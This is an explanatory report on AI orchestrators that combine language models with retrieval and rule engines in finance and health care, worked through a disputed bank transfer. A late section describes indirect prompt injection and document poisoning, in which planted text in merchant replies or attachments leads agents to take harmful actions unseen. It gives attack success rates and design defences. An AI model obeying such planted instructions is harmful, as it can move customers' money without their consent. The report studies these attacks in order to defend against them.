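# AI orchestrators with retrieval and rule engines in finance, health care and critical operations: how they fail and what assurance they need

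## What are these systems, and how do they handle a case?

Banks, hospitals and operators of critical services such as power and water are giving parts of their casework to software built around a language model. A case is any request that ends in a recorded action, such as a disputed payment, a repeat prescription or a work order for a pump. Business software has processed such cases for decades, but someone first had to enter the facts in the right fields. A language model can start from a telephone transcript or a letter instead. Because its output varies and can be wrong even when it reads well, institutions combine it with other software: searches that fetch current records, fixed rules that calculate what the law requires, and a controlling component that puts the steps in order. The sequence from request to recorded action is the workflow.

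### The parts

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It builds the continuation piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Training stops at some date, and the training text does not include a bank's ledger, so on its own a model has no access to this morning's balance or last week's change of policy.

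In retrieval, a program searches documents or records and pastes the results into the model's input as evidence. The term covers two different operations. Looking up an account by its number either returns that account's record or fails with an error. Searching a policy library for passages that resemble a question usually returns a ranked list, even if the top passage doesn't answer the question.

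The model uses other software by making tool calls. In each call, it writes a short structured request with the name of a function and the values to use. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the function if the model has permission, and adds the result to the model's input. Every action, such as a change to the ledger, therefore passes through ordinary code, where the institution can log, hold or refuse it.

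A rule engine applies explicitly written rules to structured facts, and the same facts always give the same result. An example of a rule is "If the transfer took place within 30 days after the first deposit, allow 20 business days; otherwise allow 10." The engine cannot process a letter, so the customer's words must first be turned into structured facts, such as a date, an amount, or a yes or no. This step is called fact extraction, and in these systems the model usually does it.

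The orchestrator decides which step runs next and passes information between steps. It can be ordinary program code or the model itself.

### Who picks the next step

When code is the orchestrator, a program written in advance sets the order of steps. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a typical small example built on n8n, a platform for connecting services in a visual editor. Every 15 minutes, the program collects new email, and a model sorts each message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing. The program then follows the branch for that category, where a model drafts a reply using instructions written for that category, and the program saves the draft. The model's choice of category determines which of the predefined branches runs.

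An agent instead gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, reads the result, picks again, and stops when it judges the task complete. Tang and colleagues classified 6,003 public n8n workflows by the model's main task, which was planning and acting in this way in about 17%, writing text in 31%, and extracting information in 18%. These workflows are shared templates, so the figures describe what people design, not what banks or hospitals run.

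In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should not be the orchestrator when the structure of the task is known. They give the example of a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages, but a model in charge of the job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Each choice the model makes could be wrong, so the chance of a run without errors falls as the number of choices grows. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, an eight-step run is free of errors 92% of the time and a fifty-step run about 60%. A stronger model raises the accuracy of each step, but the chance of an error still grows with the number of steps.

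That arithmetic is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes, and the paper's measurements only weakly support such a general claim. The paper's system, which runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a coded loop, completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, in 15 steps. The same model's entry on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 72.1% with up to 100 steps, but other differences between the two systems may explain part of the gap. Qi and colleagues also concede that open-ended exploration may work better with the model in charge. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that if a regulator has already written down the duties and deadlines, an institution gains little by having a model work them out again for every case.

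A system can also combine these designs. A program can set the order of the steps and let the model run a limited loop within one of them, such as up to ten lookups to gather evidence on a disputed payment. The limit is useful because an agent's behaviour can change without anyone rewriting its program. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warns in its final guidance of October 2026 that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or prompts (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

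In finance, agents are already fairly common. In the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of 352 financial firms reported active adoption of agentic AI between October 2025 and January 2026, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. The share was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated their own adoption, and the Centre acknowledges that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond, so the industry-wide share is probably lower. The figure also does not distinguish agents that can move money from those that only edit meeting notes.

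### A transfer the customer did not make

Suppose that a customer telephones her bank on Monday 1 June 2026. A transfer of $1,800 has left her account, she explains, and she did not authorise it. In the United States, Regulation E governs what the bank must do next. The relevant part is the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* (the CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau). A system with a coded orchestrator might take the case through these steps:

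1. Software transcribes the call, and the model sorts it. Is she disputing the transfer, or only asking whether a payment went through? Under the official commentary, an inquiry that asserts no error does not set off the procedure. A dispute does, and spoken notice is enough.
2. The program looks up the account record and searches for the bank's current policy on disputes.
3. The model extracts the facts from the transcript and the records.
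4. The rule engine computes the deadlines and any provisional credit, meaning money that the bank puts back while it investigates.
5. The model drafts the dispute: what happened, when, how much, and why the customer believes it is an error.
6. The customer confirms the draft. Where the bank's policy calls for it, an employee checks the case too, with the power to change or stop it. That check is human review.
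7. The program submits the dispute and posts the credit. This is a consequential action, one that can harm a person, an institution or a service and may be hard to reverse.
8. The program notifies the customer.

Step 4 looks like simple date arithmetic, but it depends on a surprising number of facts:

| Fact | Effect under § 1005.11 |
|---|---|
| Date the bank received the notice | Starts the investigation deadlines |
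| Date the bank sent the first statement showing the transfer | The procedure binds the bank if the notice arrived within 60 days of it |
| Dates of the first deposit and of the transfer | If the transfer fell within 30 days after the first deposit, 10 business days become 20 and 45 days become 90 |
| Kind of transfer, and where it began | For a debit card purchase at a point of sale, or a transfer begun outside a US state, 45 days become 90 |
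| Amount, and whether interest applies | Set the size of the credit |
| Whether the bank required written confirmation of a spoken notice and did not get it within 10 business days | If so, the bank need not give provisional credit |
| Whether the account falls under Regulation T, on securities credit from brokers and dealers | If so, the bank need not give provisional credit |
| Whether the bank has a reasonable basis to believe that an unauthorised transfer occurred, and has met the separate conditions on customer liability | If so, the bank may hold back up to $50 |

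For an established account and an online transfer begun inside the country, the engine returns Monday 15 June as the bank's deadline for determining whether an error occurred. If the bank needs longer, it may take until Thursday 16 July, but it must credit the customer $1,800 by 15 June, or at least $1,750 if it can justify withholding $50. It then has two business days to tell her the amount and date of the credit, and she must have full use of the money during the investigation. If the transfer had come three weeks after her first deposit, the 15 June deadline would move to 30 June (for a bank that closes on the 19 June holiday) and the 16 July deadline to 30 August.

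The regulation requires the bank to begin investigating promptly after a spoken notice, without waiting for written confirmation. The workflow must therefore start the investigation even if the customer stops responding at step 6. Holding the case until she approves the draft would break the regulation, however accurate the draft is. The bank must determine through its investigation, not the engine, whether she authorised the transfer. It bears the burden of proof, so the transfer counts as unauthorised if the bank cannot establish that she authorised it (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*).

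### Five ways to combine a model with rules

Step 4 shows one way to join a model to rules. There are at least four others, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

Routing rules act before the model receives anything. Code reads the fields that the bank already holds and might, for example, send disputes above $10,000 to staff and brokerage accounts to a separate queue. The rules don't limit what the model does with the cases it receives, and they can use only what is already in a field. If a caller mentions that her son had her phone that day, the remark appears only in the transcript, so the rules can't use it.

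Output checks run after the model. The model writes its answer in a fixed format, and rules accept it, reject it or send it back. For example, the bank's rules block any letter that promises the credit for later than 15 June. Tang and colleagues found that many n8n workflows do light processing or routing after the model, but that structured fallback paths, repair loops and human approval gates were relatively uncommon. The model still composes the entire first answer. A check catches only errors that somebody foresaw and that a rule can test for, so a letter with the right date but a misleading paragraph passes.

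When the rule engine is a tool, as in the transfer case, the model supplies the facts and then puts the result into words. If the model is also the orchestrator, it also decides whether to call the engine. It could skip the call and state a deadline from memory, which would often be correct but would leave no calculation on file. In the eight steps above, the program calls the engine every time, so the model cannot skip it.

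A model can also draft the rules offline, weeks before any customer calls. Translating a law, policy or guideline into rules that a computer can execute, known as rule formalisation, is slow work for lawyers and programmers. A model can quickly produce a first version of the table above, which people then review, test and freeze. Qi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for software in general: a model proposes a function, the system accepts it only once it passes the tests, and from then on it runs like any other code. The model doesn't affect the rule on the day of the call, but its earlier reading of the text remains in the code. Fixed execution therefore makes decisions repeatable but not necessarily right. If the model read "10 business days" as 10 calendar days and no test spanned a weekend, every customer gets the same wrong date.

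Finally, the bank can put the text of the regulation into the prompt and have the model apply it. The model must then find the provision, read the exceptions and count the days. Qi and colleagues contend that this makes compliance a matter of chance. Given twenty or more rules at once, they say, a model follows some and loses track of others by the fifth step, and adding rules can make compliance worse. They base this on earlier studies and did not measure it themselves, and a current model may well cope with a text as short as § 1005.11. On the other hand, the method needs no formalisation project, can use an amended text as soon as someone loads it, and can at least attempt phrases such as "reasonable basis", which date arithmetic cannot settle.

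A working system will probably use several of these together. The bank in the example could route large disputes to staff, call the engine for the dates, and check the letter before it goes out, but still rely on the model's reading at step 1 to tell a dispute from an inquiry.

### Why institutions accept the complexity

One reason to use retrieval is to give the model current information. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) supplied by outside companies. Such a firm may have little control over what the model learned in training, but it can replace a policy document, and retrieval can deliver the new version on the next call.

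Another is repeatable decisions. People make mundane mistakes in applying Regulation E. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, examiners have found institutions that took more than 10 business days to investigate without giving provisional credit, gave the credit late, or left out the interest. A rule engine with the right facts calculates the deadline and the interest the same way in every case.

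The system also needs an audit trail, a record of what happened in a case and on what basis. A bank that finds no error must send the customer a written explanation that mentions her right to request the documents it relied on. If she requests them, the bank must supply copies in an understandable form. Benton suggests that compliance departments sample past denials and confirm that employees reviewed all the relevant information. To check an automated case in the same way, the bank needs the transcript, the extracted facts, the versions of the policy and the rules, the engine's result and the name of anyone who approved it. A rule engine can list the rules it applied, but a model's explanation of its own answer is more generated text and may not match how the model produced the answer.

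An audit trail records what a system did in one case. Assurance addresses whether the bank should let the system handle such cases at all. It is the work of producing and independently checking evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case is the structured argument that links a claim about safety or compliance to that evidence. The stated use has to be specific. For the transfer system, the claim might be that it can take telephone reports in English about consumer accounts and post provisional credits of up to $2,000 without an employee's approval, while meeting the duties in § 1005.11. If the bank later adds Spanish, raises the limit or changes the model, it must support a new claim, and someone must work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

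## What goes wrong when the system looks up evidence?

In the disputed-transfer case, the program looks up the account and searches for the bank's policy before the model extracts any facts. If the search returns last year's policy, the rule engine can calculate correctly and still apply the wrong limit, without raising an error. Most retrieval errors are silent failures like this, where the output is wrong but no alarm goes off.

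Retrieval can help a model avoid relying on outdated text. *Legal-R1* (2026) reports that adding retrieval raised the score on 364 of 500 test requests for the exact text of Chinese statutes. Without retrieval, the model reproduced an older version of a consumer law that lacked a clause on personal information.

Retrieval has also changed the typical error. A Stanford evaluation published in 2025 found that commercial legal research tools still invented content in a substantial share of queries. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which reviews that work, argues that legal AI without retrieval made up citations outright, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. These errors are harder to spot because a reader who opens the citation finds a genuine document.

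### How a search misses the governing text

A program splits each document in the library into passages in advance, often a paragraph to a page long. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores the embeddings in an index. When a case arrives, the program turns the question into a query, computes the query's embedding, ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to it, and pastes the top few passages into the model's input.

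Splitting documents can separate a rule from the exception or definition it depends on. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety law. Whether a storey counts as a "windowless floor", which can trigger a duty to install sprinklers, depends on the ratio of its openings to its floor area. The fire-safety decree states the ratio but leaves the definition of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. A question about windowless floors resembles the first provision much more than the second, so a similarity search may return only the first. Chae and colleagues had a program follow the citations in each retrieved provision. This raised the share of relevant provisions that appeared in the top ten results from 49% to 53% with one embedding model and from 54% to 55% with another.

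A system that indexes passages by meaning can retrieve one that resembles the question but doesn't apply to the case. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a bank changes a period in its policy from 30 days to 60, both versions are about equally close to a customer's question. Two states' versions of the same rule can look just as similar.

The right document may also be missing from the library, and even experts find such gaps hard to notice. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested research tools on unemployment law in all 50 US states, using an answer key that the Department of Labor had compiled. The best tool scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent false positives against the statutes, they found that many were valid provisions the Department had omitted. Counting these as correct raised the score to 92%.

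Retrieval also depends on how the program forms the query. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical professionals judge the passages retrieved for 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients, and half imitated the US medical licensing examination, which presents each question with a history and symptoms. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the examination questions. For 31% of all questions, none of the top 16 passages was relevant.

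Searches of financial filings can also return a passage that fits the question but concerns the wrong company or year. A bank's search could similarly return the record of another customer with the same name. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,472 US securities filings by 43 companies. Given the correct passages, GPT-5 with web search answered 43% to 44% of questions fully correctly, whether they concerned one passage, several companies or several years. With five retrieved passages, its best scores across five search methods were 26% for single passages, 19% for several years and 11% for several companies. The runs with retrieved passages used a smaller sample, so the gap is approximate. Human experts scored 83% to 92%, which suggests that GPT-5 also had trouble reading the correct passages. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*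 (2026) found both problems among 20,682 failures by twenty models, with about 49% involving retrieval and 45% comprehension.

A program can look up numbers and limits without any ranking. The bank can keep its credit ceilings in a table and look them up by product and date, and it can look up a customer's record by account number instead of by name. *L-MARS* (2025) describes a system without such a table that was asked for the exact date a new settlement rule for securities trades took effect. The system found general discussions of the policy but missed the date. A table lookup would have either returned the date or visibly failed.

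Exact lookup can also fail. It returns whatever someone entered, so a mistyped account number that happens to exist brings back a stranger's record, and it cannot find a qualification worded differently from the query. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of search methods shows a similar trade-off. Keyword search, which matches exact terms, found evidence from the right year for 94% of the multi-year questions, against 75% for embedding search. But companies describe the same things in different words, and on questions comparing them, keyword search retrieved evidence on several companies only 10% of the time, against 24% for embedding search. Combining the two did not reliably help. On questions about a single passage, an equal mix put the right passage in the top ten 17% of the time, less often than either method alone.

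### Which version applies

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how an outdated document affects a model that can give the current answer without it. They collected 317 cases in which official medical guidance, law, software documentation or platform policy had changed. They first asked each model about each case without any document and kept the cases it answered correctly. Then they added one genuine but superseded document and asked again.

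In a medical test of about 50 cases per model, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Banks and hospitals have good reason to tell a model to rely only on the supplied documents, since this discourages it from making things up, but it probably also makes a stale document more dangerous. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did no better. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, although the paper reports this stress test alongside the runs with the stronger instruction, which may have contributed to the result.

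Printing a date on the document is a weak remedy. In a separate experiment on 50 changes, Ahmed and colleagues varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, and the models hardly changed their answers. When the prompt gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, and in all 50 when a small table gave the dates. Smaller models improved less. An institution should therefore record when each rule starts and stops applying, and either filter on those dates or state them in the prompt.

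A system can retrieve the newest version of a rule when an older one applies. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German auditor whose negligent report of March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a system that applies current law awards the company too much. A bank faces the same problem when it reviews a complaint about an event from two years ago.

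Prior and colleagues tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Some questions depended on amendments made after the model's training, and others on a version of the law that no longer applies. The date-filtered systems took the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. A judging model scored the answers, and a legal expert's scores for a sample of 192 agreed closely with the model's. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for questions about a single provision. Ranges cover two ways of choosing among the provisions that passed the date filter.

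| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval | Right version fully applied, with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40% | 47% | 83% | 73–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24% | 63% | 83–87% | 70–71% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, earlier version | 50% | 47% | 73% | 48–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% | 68–73% |
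| DeepSeek v3.2, earlier version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% | 47–48% |

The date filter worked better than ordinary web search for every model, but the last column shows how much it left unsolved. Many questions have a yes-or-no outcome, so a model can reach the right conclusion while applying the wrong version. The questions also stated the relevant date, whereas a transcript of a bank call may contain the dates of the transfer, the statement and the call, and the program must identify which date determines the rule that applies.

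Dates in the library can mislead too. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) explains that a replacement can carry an earlier date than the text it replaces, because publication and entry into force are separate events. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that stores jurisdiction, effective dates and replacement as separate fields. One of its test questions concerns a 2023 municipal guideline that expired in May 2025, after which a separate 2024 document governed. Whoever loaded the guideline in 2023 could not have recorded its successor. Unless staff or software update old entries whenever a new document arrives, the index will go out of date while the system keeps running.

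Even when a source gives correct dates, the system's answer may omit them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system on building regulations and found that it presented a provision not yet in force as current law in one in five answers to time-related questions. In one case it cited the correct 2026 booklet but left out the date on which the rule would start. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a provision was in force, so the model could use the information but did not include it without being asked.

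### When the evidence is not enough

After the search, the model has to pick out the useful passages, and in the medical study it often chose poorly. GPT-4o had about 3.5 relevant passages available per question, but on average it cited 1.8 of them, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. The share of its answers without a factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Both models in the study date from 2024, and the questions covered general medicine, much of which the models already knew. The German results probably look so different because no model can know about an amendment made after its training. If so, retrieval should help most with facts the model cannot have learned, such as a customer's balance.

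Kim and colleagues then trained a small model to discard irrelevant passages and used the main model's first answer as a new search query. With both remedies, GPT-4o's accuracy on two harder medical tests rose by 3.4 and 6.6 points above its level without retrieval, but it did not improve on three tests where the model already did well. A filter like this checks each passage separately, so it can keep five relevant passages that together still lack the decisive fact.

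A model can treat such a gap as evidence that nothing happened, which can be worse than leaving it open. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a system was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved documents covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company "did not raise any funds". If the bank's system made the same mistake with a file that had no record of a customer's first call, it would conclude that she never called, which could put her outside the 60-day limit.

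Chae and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when evidence is missing, using 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each needed two linked provisions. With both provisions, five models answered 79% to 86% correctly. The researchers then withheld the second provision and added the option that the question could not be answered from the information given. GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time, and four open models only 43% to 54%. Further training on legal text made two of the open models more accurate when they had both provisions, but less likely to decline when one was missing. A specialised model can therefore score higher on an ordinary accuracy test but be less safe with an incomplete file. Current models may decline more reliably than these older ones. An institution can test its own system by removing a necessary document and counting how often the system still answers.

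Telling a model to refuse when it lacks information may have little effect. Prior and colleagues instructed their models to return a fixed sentence in such cases. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 never used it in 115 questions about amendments it could not have known, and none of its answers received full marks for legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times. Refusals also create work for employees, who would have to handle each refused case in a working system. With retrieved provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 declined up to 20 of 84 questions that combined several provisions. In the transfer case, a refusal does not pause the deadline for the bank's investigation, so the program has to pass the case to somebody at once.

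When a task's requirements are known, ordinary code can do part of the check. Before calling the rule engine, it can require a value and a source for every fact the deadline calculation needs, and stop if either is missing. This catches empty fields, but not wrong values or exceptions that nobody included in the requirements.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

A model adds citations as it writes, and a properly formatted citation doesn't prove that the statement came from the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the inside of a model with retrieval and found that whether it adds a citation is separate from whether it drew the statement from the cited passage.

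When models write long research reports, they often cite sources that do not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and most linked pages were on the right subject. Yet the share of claims that the linked page supported ranged from 24% for an open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had two models audit citations to real papers. One judged that 16% of the citations did not support the claim, and the other judged that 11% did not. Both models read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in some papers.

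A failed citation doesn't necessarily mean a false claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 fully backed only 37% of its claims, but the share rose to 85% when a second model searched the sections Claude had read for the missing support. Most of those claims were usable for a clinician, but an auditor would treat a missing quotation as a defect even if the claim is true. If a customer asks for the documents behind a denied dispute, for example, she would get the wrong ones if the citation is wrong.

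Code can consistently confirm that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words. Deciding whether those words support the claim takes judgement, and models make mistakes when they do it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) used six models to label a benchmark of 624 claims and sources, and they split 115 times on whether the source supported the claim. Models can also raise too many false alarms. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) reviewed errors on Canadian case law and traced 56% to a judging model that had penalised harmless introductory or concluding remarks. The real errors included a citation to the wrong retrieved document and an answer that stated the opposite of a passage on solicitor-client privilege. Staff who must dismiss many false alarms may overlook errors like these.

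None of these checks would catch an accurate quotation from a superseded policy, because the document exists, the words match and they support the claim. The program also has to compare the document's dates with the date of the case.

### Documents that steer the system

The errors described so far are accidental, but outsiders can also cause errors on purpose. A model receives its instructions and evidence as one stretch of text. Even if software labels the parts, the model may still follow instructions contained in a retrieved letter.

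An outsider who gets a false document into the library or the case file can mislead the model about the facts. This is called poisoning, and the experiments with outdated documents suggest that one convincing document may be enough. In indirect prompt injection, the outsider's text contains an instruction, and the model carries it out as though it came from the institution. The outsider needs no password, because banks and hospitals routinely accept text from strangers, such as a merchant's reply to a dispute, an email attachment or a referral letter. The likely result is a bad draft if the model can only draft letters, but if it can also post credits or change a customer's address, the hidden instruction can trigger those actions before an employee has read the document.

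Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a 0.5% rate is a concern for an institution that accepts documents from anyone, because 200 attempts, if independent, would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

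Completing the user's task does not show that the system resisted an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, a judging model rated an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

The usual first defence is to label retrieved text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. *LivePI* (2026) offers some evidence that labels matter. In the agent it tested, messages from other members of a group chat carried the label reserved for the user, and attacks through them succeeded against every model. Attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Correct labelling takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, but the email results show that attacks still get through other channels. Filters and specially trained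 models also have limits. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence continue to get past it.

The design of the workflow offers firmer protection. In the transfer case, a coded orchestrator can have the model read the merchant's reply and return only a few fields, such as a date and an amount. The model has no tools at that step, so an instruction in the reply cannot make it post a credit. The instruction could still make the model return a false amount, which the program would pass on. The program should therefore take the amount from the bank's ledger and check the merchant's figure against it. Limiting what each step may do reduces the damage further. The bank should also control who can add documents to the policy library and retest the system whenever it rebuilds the index.

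## When does a rule engine fail to prevent a wrong decision?

In the disputed-transfer case, the rule engine can return a precise but wrong deadline. The bank may have built its rules from the wrong source text, such as a policy that no longer applies. It may also have encoded the right text incorrectly. For example, if a programmer entered the regulation's 45 days as business days, the outer deadline would move from 16 July to early August. The rules may also be right but applied to the wrong facts. If the customer first reported the transfer on Thursday 28 May, but the model took the date from a second call on 1 June, the engine would return a deadline of 15 June instead of 11 June. In each case, the engine would run as designed and nothing would raise an alarm.

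In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) draw a similar distinction for the engine their company, Aethis, sells. They separate retrieving the source text, formalising it as rules and executing those rules, and guarantee only the execution. Their three levels leave out how to get the facts the rules are applied to. Their main tests supplied those facts ready-made, but a bank has to get them from a telephone call.

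### Turning a statute into a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is an early and influential translation of this kind. It expresses a large part of the 1981 Act in Prolog, a programming language whose rules take the form "A if B and C". One rule makes a person a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, prompts the user for any missing facts, and can list every rule it used.

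Sergot and colleagues arrived at the rules by trial and error. Their first version concluded only that someone was a citizen. A later subsection depends on how the person acquired citizenship, so they had to rewrite the rules to record the date and the section. Another section lets children become legitimate when their parents marry, so they had to replace "parent" with "parent on a given date" throughout. They point out that programmers can rigorously derive a program from its specification, but that no equally rigorous method can justify the specification itself, a limit that faster solvers and better models have not removed.

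Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog, however, normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. If both parents are unknown, a straightforward encoding cannot prove that the child has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that there is none and withholds citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act requires. The team avoided this by having the user enter the negative facts explicitly.

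The same problem arises with Regulation E's exception from provisional credit, which applies when a required written confirmation does not arrive. If the customer's letter has arrived but nobody has scanned it into the case file, an engine that treats missing information as false would withhold $1,800 from her. The field needs a third value, "unknown", that sends the case to an employee. Logic software can leave such questions undecided. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared models with a logic solver on formalised legal text and found that the solver labelled a substantial share of cases as unsettled for lack of information and was notably more cautious than the models.

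### How well models write the rules

Independent evidence on models that translate law into code is encouraging but mixed. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Georgetown University report, describes experiments conducted between June 2024 and February 2025. The experiments tested commercial models on policies from seven states for two US benefit programmes, food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid. The report concludes that models can help produce code from policy, but still need outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the logic is complex.

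When a language model translates law into a program, the results depend heavily on the model. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), smaller models solved at most a handful of tax cases when they had to translate the facts and some of the statute into a logic program without worked examples. All the larger models solved at least 10%, and OpenAI's o3 did better this way than in any other setting. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a system in which models turn US tax forms and instructions into programs, then repair them using returns generated by a free tax package. On separate test returns, the repaired programs scored from 0% to 100% on the strictest measure, depending on the model. Tax forms are a favourable case because they already set out the law as a calculation.

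A high score can also mislead if the person who wrote the answer key read the law the same way as the model. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested this with the South Korean rules that determine which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Bae had four models write programs from the law and compared the programs' decisions with those of a rule he had written himself and with 10,901 annual statements in which 1,677 listed companies disclosed their status.

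Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's rule 98.9% of the time but with the companies' disclosures only 89.0% of the time. Bae's rule agreed with the disclosures 89.1% of the time. Testing the programs only against Bae's reading of the provisions would therefore have made them look almost perfect. Many of the decisions were also easy, since programs that Gemini wrote without any legal text still matched 86.6% of the disclosures.

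The companies assessed themselves, so some of the remaining 11% may be their mistakes. Bae examined 60 of the disagreements. About 32% seemed to come from ownership tests that he had left out of his rule because he lacked the data, and 27% from a grace period that a company had probably used up before his records began. A missing rule and a missing fact can look the same in the output, because the engine returns the answer that the remaining rules and facts support.

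Errors over dates occurred even when the main text was current. South Korea changed its size limits in 2015, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this clause and a related limit on the grace period to Bae's rule raised its agreement from 83–86% to 89–90% for those years. For the companies covered by the clause, Claude Opus 5.5's programs for 2015 matched 93.5% of disclosures when the model received a fuller set of provisions, but only 34.8% when it received a short list of the main ones.

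A system that always uses the newest document can apply rules before they take effect. The US tax authority, for example, publishes next year's amounts in the autumn. Applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of Bae's test returns. Programmers also make mistakes when they update such rules by hand, according to *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025). An institution needs to keep every version of its rules and record the dates and cases each one governs.

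### How to check them

The most direct way to check the rules is to test them on cases with known answers. An expert records each case's facts and the outcome the law requires, and the bank runs every new version of the rules against the whole set. Simpson and colleagues use ordinary cases, borderline cases and cases that test rare exceptions. They treat these tests as their main safeguard, but acknowledge that no independent reviewer has checked their generated rules against authoritative legal interpretations. Ideally, someone who didn't write the rules sets the expected answers, because the same person could repeat a misreading of the law in both.

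Some tests don't require knowing the correct answer in advance. For example, raising the disputed amount by $100 should never reduce the provisional credit. Bae used tests of this kind, such as checking that a company far below every size limit qualifies. These tests are easy to run on thousands of invented cases, but they still depend on someone's reading of the law.

A logic solver can search for problems that nobody has thought to test. It takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make all of them true at once. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes how a model prepares the solver's input by reading a policy document, defining the variables, and writing each rule as a formula over them.

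Suppose the bank's internal policy caps automatic credits at $1,000, while its encoding of Regulation E requires a credit of at least the disputed amount minus $50. No credit can satisfy both rules when the disputed amount is above $1,050, and a solver will find this at once. Without this check, an engine might apply whichever rule comes first, and the customer with the $1,800 dispute could get $1,000. The same method finds gaps. If one rule covers transfers made fewer than 30 days after the first deposit and another covers those made more than 30 days after it, the solver can show that a transfer made on day 30 has no deadline.

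A consistency check shows only that the rules don't contradict each other, so rules that pass can still misstate the law. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law that regenerates its encoding of the law if the provisions contradict each other. In cases with a known violation, it also adjusts the encoding until the solver finds the expected conflict between the law and the facts. This adjustment can correct a real mistake, but it can also fit the rules to one case, so the bank should test the result on cases not used in the repair.

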